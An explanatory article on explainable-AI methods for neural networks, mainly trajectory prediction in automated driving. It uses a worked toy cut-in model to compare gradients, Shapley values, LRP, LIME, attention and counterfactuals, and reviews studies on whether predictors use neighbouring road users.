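# Explainable artificial intelligence for neural networks and its use in driving prediction models

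## What explainable AI aims at, and what a driving prediction model does

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research area that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models, especially neural networks, understandable to people. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by its developers, so they often cannot explain why it produced a particular output.

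This causes trouble in automated driving, among other fields. Many driving systems contain a prediction model, a network that forecasts where nearby road users will move over the next few seconds. The car brakes or keeps its speed partly based on that forecast. A wrong forecast can lead to an injury, and engineers who cannot find out why it was wrong will struggle to prevent the next one.

### What a neural network computes

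A neural network is a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic. The first layer takes in a list of numbers, such as a car's past positions, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero) and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the right answers. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) contrasts neural networks with older symbolic AI, which worked on explicit logical statements. A person could follow a chain of such statements, but nobody can follow millions of learned weights in the same way.

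Size is only part of the difficulty, and a small invented example makes the other part visible. A car in the lane next to ours may cut in ahead of us. A toy prediction model receives three yes/no inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: T (a slow truck is ahead of that car), G (there is a gap in our lane) and S (its indicator is on). The output is the log-odds of cutting in:

$$f = -3 + T + G + 3TG + S$$

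Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement. Zero means an even chance, and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-f})$. With a truck and a gap but no indicator, $f = 2$ and the probability is 0.88. There are only eight possible situations:

| T (truck) | G (gap) | S (indicator) | f | Probability of cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | -3 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | -2 | 0.12 |
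| 1 | 0 | 0 | -2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | -2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | -1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

The term $3TG$ has most of the effect. A truck or a gap alone changes the prediction little, but together they make a cut-in likely.

Two different networks, each with a single hidden unit, can compute this function exactly. The first uses the unit $h = \max(0,\, T+G-1)$, which equals 1 only when truck and gap are both present, and computes $f = -3 + T + G + 3h + S$. The second uses the unit $h' = \max(0,\, 1-T-G)$, which equals 1 only when both are absent, and computes $f = -6 + 4T + 4G + 3h' + S$. The two networks give the same output in all eight situations, but the direct weight on the truck is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Someone who read the weights as reasons would conclude that the truck counts as much as the indicator in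 the first network and four times as much in the second.

This takes a minute to work out on paper for a network with one hidden unit, but it is practically impossible for a network with millions. Corbett-Clark (1998) noted in *Explanation from Neural Networks* that a network draws the boundaries between its classes only implicitly, through weights that "do not lend themselves to simple analysis".

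### Who wants an explanation, and for what

How good an explanation is depends on its audience. In the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define a system as explainable to a given audience if it supplies details or reasons that make its functioning clear to that audience. For driving, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues sort the audiences into road users, developers, regulators together with insurers, and car company management in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021).

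Engineers want to find faults. Suppose the toy model gives the neighbouring car a 12 per cent chance of cutting in, and it cuts in. If the record shows T = 1 and G = 0 although a gap was clearly visible, the forecast was reasonable given its inputs and the fault lies in the sensing. If the record shows T = 1 and G = 1, the fault lies in the forecasting. These faults need different repairs, and the 12 per cent output alone does not distinguish them.

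Safety assessors have to judge whether the car behaves reliably in all the conditions in which it will drive, and whether someone outside the company can check that, so they care less about any single case. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system traceable if an external auditor can follow the causal chain from input to output. By their account, any system that relies on a black box fails this standard, and a system made entirely of readable parts can still fail it because it is too large.

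For drivers and passengers, the usual aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the car can do. How useful an explanation is to them depends on the level of automation. At Level 3 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale, the driver may attend to other things but has to take over when the system reaches its limits, so a hint that the car has misjudged a nearby road user could matter a great deal. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over, so a passenger can do little with an explanation beyond feeling better or worse about the ride.

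After a crash, regulators and insurers want to know whether an inappropriate decision by the car caused it. Atakishiyev and colleagues link explanation to the questions of who is responsible and who compensates the injured. Investigators need to know what actually produced the model's output at that moment. An explanation that merely fits the outcome is worse than none, since it may put the blame in the wrong place.

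### From rule extraction to the DARPA programme

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the idea of transparent AI systems to a 1958 proposal by John McCarthy, and the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. Early symbolic systems could print the steps of their inference, but Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings was not a sufficient explanation, and that the systems could not handle real-world complexity.

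When neural networks began to outperform such systems, researchers tried to extract rules from the networks. By the mid-1990s there were enough of these techniques to survey. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some capability for explanation.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presents TREPAN, a technique from those years that builds a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) to copy a trained network's answers. TREPAN generates input cases, has the network classify them, and grows the tree from the results. Ordinary decision-tree methods run short of examples in the lower branches, but TREPAN can generate as many as it needs. Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing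 each test, and they limited the trees to 15 tests so that people could still read them.

They then measured fidelity, the share of test cases in which the tree and the network give the same answer. It ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent across four data sets. On heart-disease records, the network was right in 84.5 per cent of cases, the readable tree extracted from it in 81.8 per cent, and a tree learned directly from the data by a conventional method of the day in 71.0 per cent.

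A fidelity of 85.7 per cent means that the tree and the network disagree in one case out of seven, and in those cases the tree explains an answer that the network did not give. Corbett-Clark listed this lack of equivalence among the standing defects of the methods of the time. Two models can also give the same answer for different reasons, which fidelity does not measure. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

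XAI became a large field under that name through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the plan for a DARPA research programme to prospective bidders, and it included the psychology of explanation alongside the technical work. The programme started in May 2017. Its working definition of explainable AI, given by Gunning and Aha, is AI systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. Most methods called XAI today are meant to explain only the rationale, usually for one output at a time.

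DARPA backed three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks so that they learn more readable features or generate explanations alongside their answers. "Interpretable models" meant using other kinds of machine learning with a more structured or causal form. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a black box to infer an approximate, readable model, which applies TREPAN's idea to larger networks. Driving was among the test problems. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to demonstrate its methods on vehicle control, using recorded drives and the driving simulator CARLA.

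The programme started from the belief that the most accurate methods are the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they label notional, meaning that it shows an expected relationship rather than measured data. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that this trade-off may arguably not exist.

DARPA also decided that explanations had to be tested with people, because no automatic score could settle whether an explanation works. The criteria were whether users are satisfied, perform their task better, trust the system when they should, and have a correct mental model (their own idea of how the system works and what it will do next). In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek counts 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies.

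### Kinds of explanation

Authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand how the input caused the output. They call it explainable if it also outputs an explanation, which may or may not match what happened inside the system. Atakishiyev and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the words interchangeably, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) describes the same habit across the literature. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which usage each follows. The phrase "interpretable by design" causes less confusion, since it applies to a model whose own working steps a person can read.

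Post hoc methods, by contrast, explain a network that is already trained and was not built to explain itself. TREPAN's trees are an example. The main advantage of these methods is that they work on almost any network, but the explanation remains separate from the network. Models that are interpretable by design avoid that problem, and Kuznietsov and colleagues consider them generally more trustworthy and easier to verify. They also note that these models require expert knowledge to make their steps meaningful, and that reading the result still takes training that most passengers do not have.

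Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one case. For example, this car will probably cut in because it is stuck behind a truck and there is a gap beside it. A global explanation covers the whole model. For the toy model, it would include that the indicator always adds 1 to the log-odds, while a gap adds 1 without a truck and 4 with one. No single case contains this information, and it is hard to work out from many local explanations.

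For safety, the most important distinction is between faithful explanations, which describe what actually produced the output, and plausible ones that only sound right. In the last row of the table, where truck, gap and indicator are all present, the model gives a 0.95 probability that the vehicle will cut in. Switching the indicator off lowers this only to 0.88, while closing the gap instead lowers it to 0.27. "It will cut in because it is signalling", the explanation most drivers would give, is therefore nearly worthless as an account of this model. Anybody can run this check on eight rows, but it is laborious on a real network, and judging an explanation sensible does not replace it. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that when a method scores how important each input was, one can often alter an "important" input without changing the output.

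Some networks produce an intermediate output, which is a readable quantity between the input and the final result, such as the label "cut in". Its value depends on whether the network uses it to produce the final result. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of predicting a manoeuvre and a path together. In some models, the manoeuvre and the path are separate outputs computed from shared internal features. In others, the network predicts the manoeuvre first and then uses it to guide the path prediction.

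The two designs can look the same on a screen, but in the branching design the label is a side output for people to see, and the predicted path does not depend on it. The label and the path usually agree because they are based on the same features, but they can disagree, most likely in rare situations. An engineer can tell which design a model uses by overwriting the label, for example from "cut in" to "keep lane", and checking whether the predicted path changes.

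If the predicted path depends on the label "cut in", the label explains the path, but what produced the label still needs explaining. Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand (2025) caution in *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* that a model with readable inputs and outputs can still hide a black box.

### What a prediction model does

In a conventional driving system, software modules work in sequence. Perception turns camera, radar and laser-scanner data into a description of the scene that gives the position, and usually the speed, of each road user, such as a car or cyclist. The prediction model uses this description to forecast how the road users will move. Based on these forecasts, the planner discards paths that could lead to a collision and picks a safe one from the rest. The control module then steers, accelerates and brakes to keep the vehicle on that path.

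Okanovic and colleagues define prediction as a task in which a model, at time $t$, receives a road user's trajectory from $t-\Delta\tau$ to $t$, along with any relevant information about the situation, and outputs the trajectory from $t$ to $t+\Delta T$. A trajectory is a sequence of positions, in practice a list of coordinates at regular intervals.

The main input is that past track, often with speed and heading added. The tracks of other road users matter because people react to each other. Many models also use a detailed digital map with lane markings, crossings and stop signs, usually limited to the 50 to 100 metres around the vehicle. The benefit of a map varies widely between models. Abdel Madjid and colleagues cite a 28 per cent reduction in error for VectorNet, a model that encodes lanes as sets of connected lines, while for QCNet the map lowered the error only from 0.82 to 0.78 metres.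 They also warn that models trained on clean tracks perform less accurately on the road, where tracks are noisy and incomplete.

The toy model's inputs T, G and S are much tidier than a real network's inputs, which are coordinates. If anything inside a real network corresponds to "stuck behind a slow truck", it formed during training and has no label.

The output is normally several trajectories for each road user, each with a probability, because the same past can lead to different futures. For example, a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either. A network limited to a single path with the smallest average error would tend to place it between the two, where cars don't drive. Researchers often group the possible trajectories into discrete kinds of behaviour, called behaviour modes, such as "keep lane", "yield" or "cut in". Other output formats include a grid that gives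 the probability that something will occupy each patch of road at a given moment.

Three error measures dominate the published comparisons. Each assumes that the model has output a fixed number $k$ of trajectories for a road user:

- **minADE** (minimum average displacement error): the distance between the true path and the closest of the $k$ forecasts, averaged over all time steps.
- **minFDE** (minimum final displacement error): the distance between the true endpoint and the nearest forecast endpoint.
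- **Miss rate**: the share of cases in which none of the $k$ forecasts ends within a set distance of the true endpoint.

Miss rate usually has this meaning in benchmarks, but Abdel Madjid and colleagues use the term for the share of road users that the system overlooks entirely and never reports to the planner. They list a minADE of about 0.55 for leading entries on the Waymo benchmark, which is built from 570 hours of driving data.

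minADE and minFDE are lenient because they score only the best of the $k$ forecasts, chosen after the outcome is known, and a planner has no such hindsight. Suppose a model outputs one trajectory that stays in lane and one that cuts in, and the car cuts in. The model gets the same minADE and minFDE whether it gave the cut-in a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, although a planner would hardly treat those two forecasts alike. The negative log-likelihood, by contrast, penalises a low probability on what happened. None of these scores measures why a model made its forecast. A network can forecast the cut-in perfectly because of the truck and the gap, or because of a coincidental pattern in the recordings, and get the same score.

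Most published results also come from open-loop tests, which compare forecasts with recorded paths and leave out the planner. Closed-loop tests run the whole driving system and can show, for instance, that an over-cautious predictor makes the car stop unnecessarily.

For an end-to-end driving model, engineers train one network to go from sensor data to the vehicle's own path, without separately built modules, though they often leave the control stage separate. All parts of the network can then be tuned together for the final task. However, according to Kuznietsov and colleagues, such networks are much less interpretable and harder to assure, because it is easier to trace where an error came from in a modular system. If a modular car brakes for no visible reason, an engineer can look up what the prediction model forecast for each neighbour, whereas an end-to-end network might not contain any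 such forecast.

Designers can make a driving network produce additional outputs for engineers to inspect. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a network by Zeng and colleagues that plans a path from laser-scanner data and a map. It also outputs the objects it has detected, their expected trajectories, and a map of how undesirable each position would be for the car. Each of these outputs helps explain the chosen path only if the network used it to compute that path.

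## Explaining a trained network from its inputs and outputs

Some post hoc methods only need to run the network on chosen inputs, while others also use its gradients or internal activations. An attribution method gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

The toy cut-in model is small enough to check each method by hand. With a truck and a gap but no indicator (T = 1, G = 1, S = 0), f is 2 and the probability of cutting in is 0.88. Many methods compare a case with a reference input, called the baseline. If the baseline is all zeros (no truck, no gap, no indicator), f is −3 there, and the rise to explain is 5.

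### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training software computes gradients anyway, so they cost almost nothing. For the toy model they are:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial T} = 1 + 3G = 4, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial G} = 1 + 3T = 4, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial S} = 1$$

These gradients measure sensitivity at this one point. If the inputs came from sensors that report a degree of confidence, an engineer could conclude that a small error in the truck or gap input changes the forecast four times as much as the same error in the indicator input. The gradients don't show which inputs produced the forecast. The indicator has a gradient of 1 even though it is off and contributed nothing to the rise.

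Multiplying each gradient by its input fixes that and gives scores of 4, 4 and 0. But the scores sum to 8, and f rose by only 5. The extra 3 comes from counting the joint term 3TG twice. Removing the truck or closing the gap would eliminate the whole term, so both scores include it in full.

Gradients also shrink when the predicted probability $p$ is close to 0 or 1, because the gradient of $p$ is the gradient of the log-odds times $p(1-p)$. The gradient of $p$ for the truck is 0.42 in the present case and falls to 0.18 once the indicator is on as well. The truck has the same effect on the log-odds in both cases, but the probability has less room left to rise.

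For a camera image, a plot of the gradient's size at each pixel is called a saliency map. Raw maps are noisy, and SmoothGrad, one of the methods reviewed in *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022), averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Grad-CAM works with coarser units. The layers of a convolutional network turn an image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions and $y$ the output. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map and uses the averages as weights in a sum of the maps:

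$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The result $L$ is a heat map that an engineer can lay over the image to see, for example, whether a braking decision coincided with activity around a pedestrian. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *OCTET* that such a map can highlight a traffic light without showing whether its colour mattered, or a pedestrian without showing whether it mattered which way the person was facing.

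A more serious objection is that saliency maps may not depend on the network they are meant to explain. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods for this in 2018. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing anything the network has learned. Some methods failed, so Zemni and colleagues warn that saliency maps may merely act as edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture regardless of how the network uses them.

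In the toy model, a method that marks every input whose value is 1 would highlight the truck and the gap. People would miss the problem by eye because this is the right answer here, but the method would give the same answer for any other network given the same inputs. Gradients pass the test because they change from 4, 4 and 1 to 1, 1 and 1 when the coefficient of TG changes from 3 to 0.

The randomisation test counts against particular methods. *Generalizability Analysis* says that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation may be insensitive to the inputs or the weights, and contrasts them with Grad-CAM. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, lists all input attribution as unfaithful. That seems too sweeping, because a gradient is an exact property of the network. The usual mistake is to use it to answer a question it does not address. Passing the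 randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

Integrated gradients avoid the double counting by following the output all the way from the baseline to the actual input. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of input $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

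In the toy case, T and G both equal α along the path and S stays at 0. The gradient for the truck is therefore 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5 as α goes from 0 to 1, so the truck scores 2.5. The gap also scores 2.5, and the indicator scores 0 because its value never changes. The scores sum to 5, which equals the rise in f. The path passes through inputs that cannot occur, such as half a truck, and the method relies on what the network computes there.

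Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid impossible halves. They treat the inputs as players who produce the output together, and divide the result according to what each adds. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(A)$ the output when the inputs in a subset $A$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Then:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(A\cup\{i\}) - v(A)\big)$$

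This is the average change in f from adding input $i$, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Adding the truck before the gap raises f from −3 to −2, a change of 1. Adding it after the gap raises f from −2 to 2, a change of 4. The truck's score is therefore 2.5. The gap's score is also 2.5, and the indicator's is 0. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), which uses the popular SHAP version of the method, notes that these scores and the base value add up exactly to the model's output, which makes the scores attractive.

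But the Shapley values of 2.5 for the truck and 2.5 for the gap don't show the most important fact about this model, that the effect of each depends on the other. A model with no joint term, $f = -3 + 2.5T + 2.5G + S$, gives the same output and the same Shapley values in this case. If the gap closes, the probability falls to 0.38 in this second model but to 0.12 in the original. An engineer who had only the attributions could not tell which to expect.

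An exact calculation for $n$ inputs needs $2^n$ runs of the network, or about 17 million for 24 inputs, so in practice researchers sample a limited number of orders.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass. It starts with the output value as the "relevance" of the output unit and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

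Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. In the toy network, with the constant terms included as units, the truck receives a relevance of 4, the gap 4, the indicator 0 and the constants −6. For the three inputs, these values equal gradient times input.

A common variant of LRP, which passes relevance only along positive contributions, has a different problem. It can give different explanations for two networks whose outputs are always the same. For example, a network with the hidden unit $h = \max(0,\, T+G-1)$ and one with $h' = \max(0,\, 1-T-G)$ can both compute the toy function. With truck, gap and indicator all present, the variant gives the indicator a relevance of 0.50 in the first network and 0.33 in the second. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) lists this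 lack of "implementation invariance" as the weakness of LRP. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values don't have this problem because they depend only on the function the network computes.

### The choice of baseline

Zeros are a natural baseline for the toy model, but other baselines are just as legitimate and give different scores. The table shows Shapley values for the same car in the same situation.

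| Baseline | f at the baseline | Truck | Gap | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truck, no gap, no indicator | -3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Truck, but no gap | -2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Truck, gap and indicator | 3 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Average of all eight situations | -0.75 | 1.625 | 1.625 | -0.5 |

The rows are better read as answers to different questions than as evidence, as critics claim, that the scores are arbitrary. The second row suits an engineer who wants to know why the forecast changed when the gap opened a moment ago. The third explains why the probability was not even higher. Scores are nearly meaningless without a stated baseline, and someone who chooses the baseline after seeing the scores can support almost any explanation.

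Choosing a baseline is harder for real predictors. A pixel value of zero is black, and a network can react to a black patch. For a road user's track, all zeros might mean a car parked at the origin. Makansi and colleagues chose a baseline with a physical meaning, replacing the target's own history with a stationary track and removing a neighbour by cutting its link to the target inside the network. They then repeated the analysis on one data set, replacing the removed neighbours with random ones from other scenes, and reached the same conclusions. Repeating the analysis with a different baseline is the best available answer to the objection, because it shows whether a finding depends on the baseline.

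### Local surrogates

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a small readable model that imitates the network near one case. It generates variations of the input, runs the network on each, gives more weight to those close to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms:

$$\min_g \ \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate, $\pi(z)$ is the weight of variation $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for the surrogate's complexity. TREPAN used the same idea but fitted a tree to the whole network.

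The toy model has only eight possible situations, so all of them can serve as variations. If a variation's weight halves with every input that differs from the original case, and the penalty is left out, the best linear fit gives scores of 3 for the truck, 3 for the gap and 1 for the indicator. If all eight situations count equally, the truck and the gap score 2.5 each. If the weights fall off very steeply, they score almost 4 each. LIME's scores can therefore fall anywhere between the integrated-gradient score and the plain gradient, depending on the width the user sets.

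An engineer can detect a surrogate's errors by comparing it with the network. With halving weights, the fit gives f = 1.67 for the case itself, where the true value is 2, and −4.33 with neither truck nor gap, where the true value is −3. The surrogate is linear, so it cannot represent joint effects, which are common in traffic. Random changes to a recorded track can also produce cars that jump sideways, and a surrogate fitted to such tracks will partly describe how the network treats impossible traffic.

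### Do trajectory predictors use other road users?

Designers of prediction models often credit part of the models' accuracy to learned interactions between road users. Makansi and colleagues tested this with Shapley values. They attributed the prediction error, rather than the predicted path, to the inputs, so each score shows how much an input improved the prediction. They took the highest score of any neighbour in each scene and averaged these scores over the data set to obtain a "social interaction score".

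The study examined Trajectron++, PECNet and Social-STGCNN, which were leading models at the time, and a version of Trajectron++ strengthened to treat each neighbour separately. The neighbours' score was close to zero on two datasets of pedestrian and campus traffic and on nuScenes, which contains about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A random road user pasted in from elsewhere scored almost the same as the real neighbours. When all neighbours were removed, the minADE of Trajectron++ on nuScenes stayed at 0.49.

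The models could learn interactions. When Makansi and colleagues trained them on tracks of professional basketball players, removing neighbours raised the strengthened model's error from 4.78 to 7.49. The models apparently made little use of neighbours in the driving data because most cars continue as before. This is a problem for safety, since the rare scenes where another car forces a reaction matter most but barely affect average error. Makansi and colleagues also caution that neighbours may influence real drivers even when their score is low, because a low score shows only that the model did not use them to predict better.

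Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Traj-Explainer*, applied a similar analysis to their own model on Waymo data and got a different order. The map ranked first, followed by traffic signs, neighbours and the car's own history. They attribute the history's low rank to redundancy, because the past track adds little once the map is known. They also take the ranking's agreement with human driving experience as a sign that the model learned correctly.

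Neither argument is strong. Shapley values give equal scores to two inputs that are interchangeable for the model, so redundancy alone cannot explain why one ranks first and the other last. The short history may play a part, because the model had to forecast eight seconds of movement from one second of data. A ranking that looks sensible to people does not show that the model is right, and most drivers would probably have accepted the opposite order as well.

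*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., April 2026) examines the same question with newer models. It calculates a Shapley value for each individual neighbour, again for its effect on accuracy, and compares the models' errors with all neighbours present, with only the helpful ones, and with none. The table gives the minADE, which can be compared within a row but not between data sets.

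| Model | Data | All neighbours | Helpful ones only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

Jost and colleagues conclude that many neighbours make predictions worse and largely cancel out the benefit of the few that help. The figures support this for QEANet, where removing all neighbours raises the error by only 6 per cent, but much less for MTR and EDA, which lose a quarter or more of their accuracy without neighbours and gain under 1 per cent from dropping the harmful ones. The middle column is also biased towards showing an improvement, because identifying the helpful neighbours requires the true future path. Even a model that reacted to neighbours at random would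 seem to improve if someone afterwards removed the reactions that happened to increase its error.

Their results on retraining are more troubling. When they ran one trained QEANet repeatedly with different random seeds, the neighbours that helped were consistent across runs. But across five copies trained on the same data from different random starting points, agreement on which neighbours helped was about what would be expected by chance. An engineer who studies one version of a predictor and finds that it attends to the right cars has therefore learned little about the next version, even if both have the same error.

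Jost and colleagues also compared the scores with human labels of which road users were causally relevant. Relevant road users were only slightly more likely to help the prediction, and irrelevant ones helped or harmed it at chance rates. Yet removing the relevant road users changed MTR's error by 61.7 per cent, against 12.7 per cent for the irrelevant ones. The network therefore responds more strongly to relevant road users, but this does not reliably improve its predictions, and it responds to irrelevant ones more than it should. A filter that limits how much information about neighbours can pass reduced the effect of removing irrelevant road users to 11.6 per cent, but did not make the retrained models agree.

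### Inputs that go together

Correlation between inputs probably explains part of this disagreement. Suppose the toy model had another input D, meaning "the neighbouring car has slowed down", which always equals T in the recordings because a car behind a slow truck slows down. One training run may produce a network that uses T and another a network that uses D instead, and both would fit the recordings equally well. Shapley values with the zero baseline give the truck 2.5 in the first network and 0 in the second, and both sets of scores are correct. The networks would behave differently only in situations missing from the recordings, such as when the neighbouring car slows down for a pedestrian.

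Calculating these scores requires running the network on combinations like "truck but no slowing", which never occurred in training. Critics object that the network's output for such combinations is meaningless. The alternative is to fill in a missing input with values that are likely given the others. But T can then be inferred from D, so both get equal scores in both networks, including the one that ignores the truck.

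Makansi and colleagues describe a causal argument by Janzing and colleagues for the first approach. Dropping an input is an intervention on the model, so the input's value should not be guessed from the remaining inputs. This argument is convincing for an engineer who wants to know what the network does, but someone who wants to know which facts about traffic carry information may prefer the second approach. Neither approach can separate the effects of inputs that always occur together in the data. Separating them requires new recordings or simulated scenes in which, for example, a car slows down with no truck ahead.

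### Attention weights read as explanations

Many predictors contain attention layers, which combine information about neighbours in a weighted average. The network calculates a relevance score $e_j$ for each neighbour $j$, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the neighbours' features $v_j$:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

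The weights $\alpha_j$ come with the forecast without extra computation, and the network uses them to produce it. But each neighbour contributes the product of its weight and its feature value, so the weight alone can misrepresent the neighbour's importance. Suppose neighbour A has a weight of 0.9 and a feature value of 0.1, and neighbour B a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. A contributes 0.09 and B contributes 0.5, although a display of the weights would make A look far more important. Later layers may then amplify or discard either contribution. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often do not correlate with other measures of importance.

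Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023) defend the use of attention for road scenes in *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations*. They accept that attention is only a proxy, but argue that it is useful when each weight belongs to a real pair of road users. Their model represents a scene as a heterogeneous graph, which has different types of nodes for lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and links for their interactions. It matched the accuracy of the model it extends, with a minADE of 1.27 for five forecasts against 1.28.

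GNNExplainer is a post hoc method for graphs. It searches for a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 with one for each link, that switches off as many links as possible while keeping the predicted path the same. In a comparison, GNNExplainer and attention mostly picked out similar interactions. At a T-junction, for instance, GNNExplainer marked the pedestrians on the crossing as most important for the forecast of a right turn, and the surrounding cars as more important for the forecast of going straight on.

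The numerical tests are less encouraging. Removing the links that attention marked as important moved the forecast by at least 2 metres in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for GNNExplainer. This difference may not mean that attention chose better links, because it also marked more of them, and removing more of the graph naturally changes the forecast more. The reverse test kept only the marked links, which should have left the forecast nearly the same if they were a sufficient explanation. By the paper's definition of the measure, the forecast instead moved by at least 2 metres in 96 per cent of cases for attention and 97 per cent for GNNExplainer.

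Deleting inputs was more informative. Removing all lanes raised the model's minADE from 1.27 to 2.72, while removing all other road users raised it only to 1.38, much as Makansi and colleagues would have expected. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also noticed strong attention on pedestrians standing on the pavement who played no part in the scene. They suspect that the model used these pedestrians to locate the edge of the road, since its map contained only the centre lines of lanes. If so, the pedestrians did matter to the prediction, but a viewer would be wrong to interpret the attention weights as a sign that the model was concerned for their safety.

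### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactual explanations into the debate on automated decisions with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Zablocki illustrates the idea with a refused loan, where the explanation is that the applicant would have succeeded with 500 dollars more salary a month and three months of credit card bills paid on time. Formally, one looks for an input $x'$ close to the original $x$ that brings the model $M$ to a chosen different output $y$:

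$$\min_{x'} \ L\big(M(x'), y\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

$L$ measures how far the model still is from $y$, $d$ is the distance from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

In the toy case, closing the gap reduces the probability of a cut-in from 0.88 to 0.12. This fact about the model needs no baseline, and it includes the joint effect that Shapley values obscure by averaging. An engineer learns what would have changed the forecast and could use it as a test case. But the explanation is incomplete, because removing the truck also reduces the probability to 0.12, and a display that shows only "no gap" doesn't show that the truck was equally necessary. Some methods therefore return several counterfactuals. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes DICE, which searches for a diverse set of counterfactuals, and FACE, which searches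 for changes that someone could achieve.

When the input is an image, the search for a counterfactual can find tiny changes to many pixels that people cannot see but that change the network's decision. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that adversarial examples are formally equivalent to counterfactual explanations, because both solve the same minimisation problem. They argue that the two differ in meaning, since a change explains something only if a person can name what changed.

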